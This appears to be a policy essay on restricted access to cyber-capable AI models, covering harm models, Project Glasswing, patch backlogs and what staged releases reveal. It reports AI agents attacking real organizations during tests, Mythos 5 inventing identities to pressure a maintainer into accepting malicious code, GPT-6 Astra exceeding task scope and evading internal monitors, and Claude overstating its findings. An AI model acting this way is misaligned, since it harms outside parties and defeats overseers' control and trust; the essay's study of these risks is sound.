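Without Claude, the group would have worked more slowly and needed more labor, but it would still have had its tools, which were available to everyone. Claude was also unreliable. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic, whose report contains no technical indicators that outsiders could use to test the attribution.

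### A simple model of expected harm

How much harm access limits prevent depends on how many attackers of each type exist and what each can do. For each type, multiply five quantities, then add up the results:

expected harm = sum over attacker types of *N* × *q* × *k* × *s* × *D*

*N* is the number of people or groups of that type, and *q* is the share of them who get the restricted ability. *k* is the number of attacks each attempts in a year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage a successful attack causes. Restricting access changes only *q*.

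The numbers in the next table are invented. In the general-release column, we assume that anyone can use the unlocked version, so *q* is 100% for every type.

| Attacker | *N* | *k* | *s* | *D* | Yearly harm, general release | *q*, restricted access | Yearly harm, restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious novices | 100,000 | 1 | 1% | $0.1m | $100m | 0.1% | $0.1m |
| Lone malicious people | 1,000 | 5 | 2% | $0.2m | $20m | 1% | $0.2m |
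| Criminal groups | 50 | 20 | 5% | $0.5m | $25m | 20% | $5m |
| State-backed teams | 10 | 10 | 20% | $1m | $20m | 80% | $16m |
| Insiders | 10 | 2 | 5% | $1m | $1m | 100% | $1m |
| Total | | | | | $166m | | $22.3m |

Restricting access removes 87% of the expected harm. Novices account for 60% of the original total, and keeping them out produces about 70% of the reduction. The program fails to stop four in five state teams, but this makes little difference to the total.

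Suppose a successful attack by a state-backed team does $50 million of damage instead of $1 million, perhaps because it shuts down a port. If everything else stays the same, total harm rises to $1,146 million under general release and about $806 million under restricted access. The same controls, with the same success against every type of attacker, now remove only 30% of the harm. They still prevent more damage in dollar terms than before, because the two state teams they keep out could each do far more damage.

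In general, the fraction of harm removed is the sum of *w* × (1 − *q*) over all attacker types, where *w* is a type's share of the harm under general release and 1 − *q* is the fraction of that type the program keeps out. When one type accounts for nearly all the harm, the fraction of harm removed is close to the fraction of that type kept out, which is 20% for the state teams in the example.

Both results depend on counting *q* and *s* correctly. *q* has to include everyone who gets the ability by any route. If someone publishes a jailbreak of the public model and 30% of novices use it, the novices' contribution in the first example rises from $0.1 million to $30 million, and the reduction falls from 87% to 69%.

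*s* should count only the harm the model adds, since attackers have other tools, including open-weight models. If state teams would succeed in 18% of their attempts without the model and 20% with it, the model accounts for a tenth of their harm. In the second example, that correction alone raises the reduction from 30% to 65%. GTG-1002 suggests that the correction could be large for skilled groups, which can replace a model with more staff.

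### Which version of the sum is realistic

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each from 0 to 100 on how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

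Technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. If unskilled people can now do nearly as much as experts, keeping out the large groups at the top of the table matters more. The data include only accounts with enough detail to classify and omit attackers whom Anthropic never caught. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

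Newer models could raise *s* sharply for beginners. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, broke in on all 12 attempts, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

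A novice with that version would buy skill instead of learning it. If novices' chance of success in the first example rose from 1% to 10%, restricting access would remove 98% of the expected harm. Real networks have staff who watch for intruders. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test offers no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

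Biology looks more like the second example. Most beginners in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues failed with or without a model, but a single success by a skilled team could be catastrophic. The biological cases in Anthropic's 2026 collection involve working scientists in countries the company does not serve, and it does not accuse them of intending harm. One of them spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked that work on its better models, so the researcher used the weakest ones, which helped mainly with clerical tasks. In another case, the operator of a platform for life scientists set it up to use a competitor's more permissive model for prompts Claude would refuse.

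Anthropic concludes from these cases that the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. The cases only partly support this. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and so might easily have passed a check on whether the laboratory was real. The researcher's location would have been a clearer reason for refusal.

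### Breaches that no customer caused

In 2026 several models did damage, or tried to, even though nobody was attempting an attack, a case in which *k* and the expected harm should both be zero. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test on the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organizations during its own tests, because an outside testing environment was mistakenly connected to the open internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In August, Reuters relayed a report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

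The breaches happened during tests, so no rule about customers could have prevented them, though better isolation might have. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believes its production safeguards, which apply to customers, would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. If so, the public was better protected then from OpenAI's customers than from its test environment.

AISI had an incident of its own in July as an approved user. Developers let AISI test models with the cyber classifiers switched off, which makes it about as trustworthy a customer as a restricted program could have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges with internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other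 two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that alert people, not a technical barrier, had prevented harm in the near misses.

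Some of the causes were mundane. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, although OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks they could attack and several they could not. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The activity began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on July 28. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of that.

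AISI went on to test whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar, using simulations in which no action could reach the real world, again with the cyber classifiers off. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra completed attacks on software suppliers outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of its runs. Among earlier OpenAI models, Sol did this 6.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra occasionally completed such an attack even after AISI specified that only local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

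OpenAI's tests gave the opposite result. OpenAI planted tempting targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. Sol attacked them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had modelled its test on the Hugging Face incident and improved Astra's behaviour in similar situations, while AISI tested a different way of going out of bounds. Astra may also have noticed that AISI's environment was simulated, which AISI names as the main limitation of its results. Neither test measures how the model behaves for an ordinary customer with the safeguards on.

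### Accidents by approved users

Any approved customer can make the mistakes AISI made, and most have less experience than AISI in monitoring agents. A tester might describe the scope badly, leave a network connection open or set a task that has no legitimate solution. Guru and colleagues also describe a hypothetical beginner who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding agent. Their score adds its components instead of multiplying them, partly so that a case with no bad intent still scores above zero.

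Restricted access concentrates the risk of out-of-scope testing, because the unlocked version goes to people who use it on real networks all day. If 200 organizations each ran GPT-6 Cyber 50 times a month without standing instructions, OpenAI's measured rate of one out-of-scope test in 1,400 runs would produce about seven incidents a month. Standing instructions removed these failures in OpenAI's tests, so how a customer sets up the model could matter more than who the customer is. Training and a tested default configuration would address this risk, unlike vetting customers for honesty.

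### Internal use

A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it. Staff run the newest models for months before customers do, often with reduced safeguards, and outsiders can't see this use. Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, disclosed it before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. AISI concluded from the year's incidents that harm may come from capable agents in internal research or privileged-access settings, as well as from people misusing public models. OpenAI likewise treats a model's own unauthorized actions as a danger during internal development.

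There is a strong case that customers, journalists and regulators observe internal use less than any other kind of deployment, but the case is weaker if the developer's own monitoring counts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors everything that Astra and similar models do internally, including their written reasoning, and a model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. Some outside customers with zero data retention are monitored less closely.

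The developer's monitoring has weaknesses too. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade detection, it could sometimes get past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks fewer rules overall than Sol. But as a model's reasoning becomes less revealing, a company that relies on reading it has grounds to want outside checks.

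Longer restrictions also extend the period when a model is used mainly inside the company. OpenAI responded to the danger of internal use after the July breach by pausing certain training for two weeks and holding back larger runs for longer, which slowed its own work as well as its customers' access. In the first worked example, adding $100 million a year of harm from internal tests and use would lower the reduction from 87% to 54%, and better customer vetting would not prevent any of that added harm.

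## Restricted access as a head start for defenders

In the previous section's model of expected harm, restricting access lowers only *q*, the share of attackers who get the restricted ability. That benefit ends once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Supporters of restricted access argue that approved defenders can use the time before then, their head start, to find and repair weaknesses. Repairs lower *s*, the chance that an attack succeeds, and they keep working after the restriction ends.

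### Why a temporary lead could be enough

In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that nobody can indefinitely stop a dangerous AI capability from spreading. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that once took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Someone trying to break into a power grid needs only a model that is good enough, so rules aimed at the most advanced systems would soon fail to cover models capable of the attack.

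She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could watch the large stockpiles at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer can be lengthened if developers keep new models private for a while or researchers forecast dangerous abilities earlier. She thinks it could still be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly made already released models much better at hacking. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had made a more general case for adaptation, which they define as reducing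 the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) apply the idea to cybersecurity in *Beyond Glasswing*. In a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, they and their colleagues coined the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. The report recommended looser or tighter access depending on how dangerous a model is, but even its strictest option gives the model to a few defenders. Attackers might steal an advanced model, adapt an open one or, if they work for a state, build their own. Defenders without access to the developer's model would then face the new attacks unprepared.

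The 2025 report also proposed that a small coalition of organizations at the centre of the software supply chain use AI to find and fix flaws in their own code. Its examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three joined Project Glasswing a year later.

The argument depends on attackers getting the capability anyway, since otherwise withholding it from everyone would be safer. Defenders also have to find and repair the flaws that attackers would find, and users have to install the repairs before attackers catch up.

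### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing together on April 7, 2026. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not deploy them safely. Project Glasswing's first partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations.

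Its main evidence was a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, which the public could already use. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention, but he judged the caution justified. He also checked one of Anthropic's examples, a 27-year-old flaw that let outsiders crash servers running the OpenBSD operating system, and found the fix its developers had published in March.

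On June 2, Anthropic added roughly 150 organizations to the first 50. The new organizations came from more than 15 countries and included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In October, Anthropic reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of every severity from April to July. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added another 5,500 by October, and that more than 33,000 of all these flaws were serious. The count of serious flaws therefore roughly tripled.

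The 129,000 figure comes from 33 survey reports. Partners classified their findings differently, and fewer than half said how many flaws they had patched, often because repairs were still under way. Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater. Scaling 33 reports up to 200 partners would give a similar multiple, but this assumes that the other partners found as much as those that replied, and organizations that found little may well have been less likely to reply.

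### From finding flaws to fixing them

These totals do not measure protection, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that a defender has found but not repaired. Anthropic wrote in its May update that software security had been limited by finding flaws and was now limited by checking, reporting and patching them.

For an open-source project, Anthropic or an outside security firm first reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity. It then checks whether a fix already exists and reports the flaw in detail to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. The maintainers have to design a patch that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it. The table shows how far Anthropic had got with the serious flaws by May 22, after scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects.

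| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by a security firm or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported some of the 530 flaws without checking them, because maintainers had asked for unchecked reports directly. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them and about 1% of the serious flaws the model had flagged. Across all severities, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches, according to the mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

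Anthropic gave reasons to expect more patches. Researchers normally allow 90 days before making a flaw public, and most of that time remained. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic conceded that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, was already spending hours a day on security reports when Glasswing began.

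In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted that almost none of the flaws had patches and found the data suspicious. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic says it will publish more once users have installed the patches, because the details would help attackers before then.

By September the backlog was larger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger in which Anthropic records its reports to open-source projects. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 were recorded in the ledger, and 202 of those were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Both are less than 2% of the findings.

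Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings are real, because the ledger lists 245 findings as withdrawn, more than the number fixed. That comparison seems premature. The withdrawn findings are about 9% of the ledger, close to what one would expect from Anthropic's rate, and rejecting a report is probably quicker than fixing a flaw. His evidence on severity is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

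If maintainers fix *r* flaws a week and the head start lasts *H* weeks, they fix about *r* × *H* flaws before attackers catch up. On Anthropic's dashboard, patches rose from 97 in late May to 421 about 15 weeks later, or roughly 22 a week. At that pace, a 30-week head start would produce about 650 fixes, or 2.5% of the 26,153 findings. Doubling either the head start or the repair rate would double the number of fixes, but faster repair does not require restricting access to the model. This estimate is rough because the pace may rise as maintainers work through reports they already have, and many of the findings are minor or wrong.

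Companies have done much better with their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Claude Security customers used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could approve and install fixes themselves, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

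OpenAI's more recent work suggests that a developer can also supply the patches. In November it reported using GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and on other open-source software. The Vanguard USA gives two accounts of the kernel work. In one, the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, which OpenAI reported and the owners patched. In the other, OpenAI prepared patches for 948 "potential issues" for $1.2 million. If the first account is right, the effort produced more fixes than Anthropic's dashboard had recorded in five months.

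### How long the head start was

On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. One rival had a model nearly as capable well before that.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. By the end of April, AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished the simulated attack in two of ten attempts. Willison pointed out that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5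 was already on general sale.

The lead was larger than this suggests. Anyone could buy GPT-5.5, but its public version refused to write exploits, so an attacker had to get past the safeguards first. The Mythos Preview that AISI had tested was also an early version. In May, AISI reported that a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

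Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits. On that measure, the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Open-weight models matter more for when the head start ends, because users can remove their safeguards. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the strongest such model was GLM-5.2, released in June. It matched a closed model from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI thinks its tests probably understate what open models can do, because it made no special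 effort to get the best performance from them.

An open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026 if it came four to seven months after April 7. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't show whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos made. If Mythos was seven months ahead of trend and open models follow the trend at their usual lag, they would match Mythos between March and June 2027.

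Moonshot's Kimi K3, the first strong open model after that estimate, fell in between. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choice, which the best models did on about 20 of 41 flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

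| What attackers could get | Model | Time after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A public model with comparable early test scores, behind safeguards | GPT-5.5 | About three weeks |
| Downloadable weights for a model that sometimes completes The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | Under four months |
| Downloadable weights for a model that can take control through flaws in Chrome's engine | None in AISI and CAISI's July test | More than three months |

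Simulated networks are easier targets than well-defended real ones. The Last Ones has no staff or software to respond to attacks, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Whether anyone needed Mythos to find the flaws

Anthropic may have had little or no lead in finding flaws. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also reported five findings in curl's code, which other AI tools had already scanned, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no sign that the model found more than earlier tools had.

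Neither case is conclusive. Anthropic had already published the flaws that AISLE's small models recognized, and picking out a known flaw is probably easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, so new flaws in it are hard to find.

Epoch AI also looked at published vulnerabilities from 21 major organizations. The number of serious ones was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Glasswing brought a better model and a great deal of money at the same time, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects. It concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered.

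If public models could find many of the same flaws as Mythos, attackers could already search for them, and restricting Mythos did little to keep the flaws secret. The restriction gave maintainers more time to patch by keeping attackers from a model that was unusually good at turning flaws into working attacks. Defenders benefited from the same ability, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real, and checking whether flaws were real was one of the bottlenecks.

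Garrity's audit found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws on Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. Different searchers evidently find some of the same flaws, so attackers may find others before Anthropic reports them.

### Defenders without access

Critics object that a head start for a few hundred organizations leaves everyone else behind. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support managed access, note that the first Glasswing partners were mostly large American firms. Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which relays reporting by the news site Rest of World, says most governments and central banks did not get early access. Tech Brew reported in April that even CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, was still waiting for access when an unauthorized group got into Mythos Preview.

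Smaller organizations face the largest change. Hospitals, ports and water utilities often run old systems with few security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that many have escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, and that cheap AI attacks could end this protection. Differences in spending add to the inequality, since Mythos Preview got further in AISI's tests the more computing it used. Volunteer maintainers can't match a criminal gang's budget, yet the writer Drew Breunig, cited by Willison, concluded that defenders must now spend more on finding exploits in a system than attackers will.

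Attackers can also ignore the rules that slow defenders down. A War on the Rocks article by an executive whose company sells AI software to the military contrasts attackers, who use stolen accounts or foreign models, with American defenders, who wait for authorization, procurement and audits. Defenders had complained that the leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

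Other critics reject the strategy itself. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues for strengthening systems and supporting openness instead of ever-tighter restrictions. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that finding and patching bugs protects people better than sorting users into tiers. It also notes that Anthropic paused its rollout after a federal decision barred foreign nationals from using the models, so a foreign defender's access could depend on American policy.

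### Replies and expansions

The best reply to the charge that restricted access is unfair is that people who never use a restricted model still benefit from its results. When defenders use the model to fix a flaw in shared software such as Firefox or Linux, the fix protects a small firm that installs the update. This benefit doesn't extend to a hospital's own badly configured network or to equipment that nobody updates.

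Defenders excluded from the restricted models could still use public ones. Anthropic wrote in May that many of these could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and it gave qualifying customers the tools its partners had built. The complaint about unguarded open-weight models is harder to answer. A closed model may refuse to write an exploit that a defender wants for testing a system, while an attacker can get help from an open one. The defender can use the open model too, if the employer allows it, but then gives up the stronger closed one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's verification programs are largely meant to remove this disadvantage.

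Both companies widened access during the year. On August 21, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security and began working with security vendors to put the model in products that defenders already use. OpenAI let companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into their products and services. In October, Anthropic opened its verification program more widely, and by November OpenAI had announced a $1 billion initiative for professionals who protect infrastructure such as the power grid and water systems.

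These expansions are still small compared with Anthropic's estimate in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. The money also went mostly to computing, although the scarce resource was people's time to check and repair flaws. Glasswing provided $100 million in credits for using a model and $4 million in donations, and only the donations could pay for that time directly. Anthropic's later $35 million fund for open-source security also consists of credits, but they are for organizations that patch flaws or automate patching.

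Ee and Kraprayoon compare an unused head start to China's experience of Covid-19. Lockdowns kept infections low for two years, but weaker vaccines and low uptake among elderly people led to many deaths when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which infrastructure to protect first and to pay engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities. They also suggest that governments commit in advance to buying security products that meet a set standard, because vendors have little incentive to build tools for small, underfunded customers. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call the companies' programs important but limited in scope and propose a federal one.

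## What a limited deployment can and cannot show about safety

A restricted phase also lets the developer gather some of the safety evidence it lacked at the start, by studying how approved customers use the model for real work. OpenAI made the first deliberate attempt at this in 2019, with GPT-2.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that OpenAI planned to use what it learned from the smaller versions to decide what to do with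 the larger ones.

Four research partners studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release, either under a legal agreement that barred commercial use or through a secure interface for generating text. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism looked at how extremists could use it, and the University of Oregon studied the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognize GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further on other material.

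The Cornell survey shows how a staged release can inform a decision. Readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest version 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the largest model. But a developer that compares each version only with the one before can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

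The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 that wrote propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI released the largest model anyway, partly because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had been watching public forums, including some known for spreading disinformation. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but the discussion had declined by May, and few participants seemed to understand the technology.

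OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Solaiman and colleagues noted that state-backed groups, which they thought most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, were the hardest to observe. OpenAI's search for misuse was therefore best at finding the least capable attackers. OpenAI also could not count how often people used GPT-2, because anyone could run the published versions on their own computer.

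The experiment became harder to control as outside groups replicated GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. A student in Munich decided not to publish his copy after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI concluded that withholding the largest version would not stop a motivated attacker.

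Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own. Oren Etzioni, who ran another institute that had released a language model in stages, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer can count uses, and sees no harmful event in *n* of them. As with the 50 trials of Opus 5.5, the highest rate of harm *p* still plausible for independent uses is the one that makes (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5%. Taking logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

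*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to restricted phases of different sizes.

| Uses without a harmful event | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events that rate would cause in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 per million | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 0.03 per million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 0.001 per million | 1 |

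The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero. But to rule out a rate above one disaster per billion uses, a developer would need three billion uses without a disaster. If 200 organizations had access, each would have to use the model 15 million times.

Records of real use are weaker evidence than the table implies, because uses by the same customer are not independent. If 200 organizations each use a model 5,000 times, the developer has a record of a million uses. But if harm depends mainly on whether an organization employs a dishonest person, that record covers only 200 independent cases, and as many as 1.5% of similar organizations could still be dangerous.

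Developers also miss some harmful events. If they notice each one with probability *d*, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*), so a developer that notices one event in ten can rule out only rates above 30 per million after a million uses with no harm noticed. Anthropic's own records would probably have included no leak from the restricted phase until journalists reported the Mythos Preview breach.

A limited deployment can miss harms that are hard to trace to a model. OpenAI thought a useful detector of GPT-2's writing would have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and its own detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text. If a detector were right 95% of the time about both human and model text, and a model had written 1% of a million articles, the detector would correctly flag 9,500 articles and wrongly flag 49,500, so 84% of its flags would be wrong. A limited deployment can also miss harms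 that surface late, for example when someone learns about a software flaw during the restricted phase and exploits it a year later.

### Why the bound does not carry over to the public

Even a perfect record describes only the people who took part. For the public, the rate of harm is a mixture:

public rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*ₒ + *a* × *r*ₐ

Here *a* is the share of uses that are attacks, *r*ₒ is the rate of harm from ordinary uses, and *r*ₐ is the rate at which attacks succeed. Vetting is meant to bring *a* close to zero, so the restricted phase measures *r*ₒ and gives almost no information about *r*ₐ.

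In an invented example, one public use in 10,000 is an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, so attacks alone cause 1,000 harmful events per billion public uses. If approved users never attack, the developer could record ten million uses without a harmful event and calculate an upper bound of 300 events per billion. That bound would be correct for the approved group but less than a third of the true rate for the public.

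Approved users may not be subject to the safeguards that will apply to the public. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, were new at launch, so they had not been tested during the two months that Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview.

Early testers also use a model for different tasks than the public does. A security team scanning its own code would not have discovered how often Fable 5 refused to help students with biology homework. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose the early testers, to cover a wider range of uses. The board would also reassure testers who worried that the developer might end their access if they published unflattering results. OpenAI negotiated the GPT-2 partnerships itself, and developers still chose most of the participants in the 2026 programs.

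### What approved users can reveal

By the same rule of three, a developer needs about 3/*p* uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs at rate *p*. A fault as common as GPT-6 Cyber's one out-of-scope run in 1,400 should therefore appear within about 4,200 runs. At 50 runs a month each, 200 customers would complete that many in under two weeks.

Real work also avoids the problem that a model may recognize a laboratory test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being under evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cautions that Sol might be just as aware of being tested but show it less.

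Wrongful refusals are even easier to measure, because customers whose work stops have a reason to complain. So are the cost and speed of defensive work. By May, Anthropic and outside firms had checked 1,752 of the serious flaws reported by Mythos Preview, and 165 were not real. If the checked flaws were typical, the false-alarm rate is 9.4%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. If a rare harm did not occur in 1,752 uses, that would only show that it happened less than about once in 580 uses.

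A developer's past conversations with users may be a better sample of ordinary use than the conversations of its approved customers. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final answer to each, and used software to label the results. It could then forecast how often Sol would break its policies without exposing users to the bad answers. For example, it forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy.

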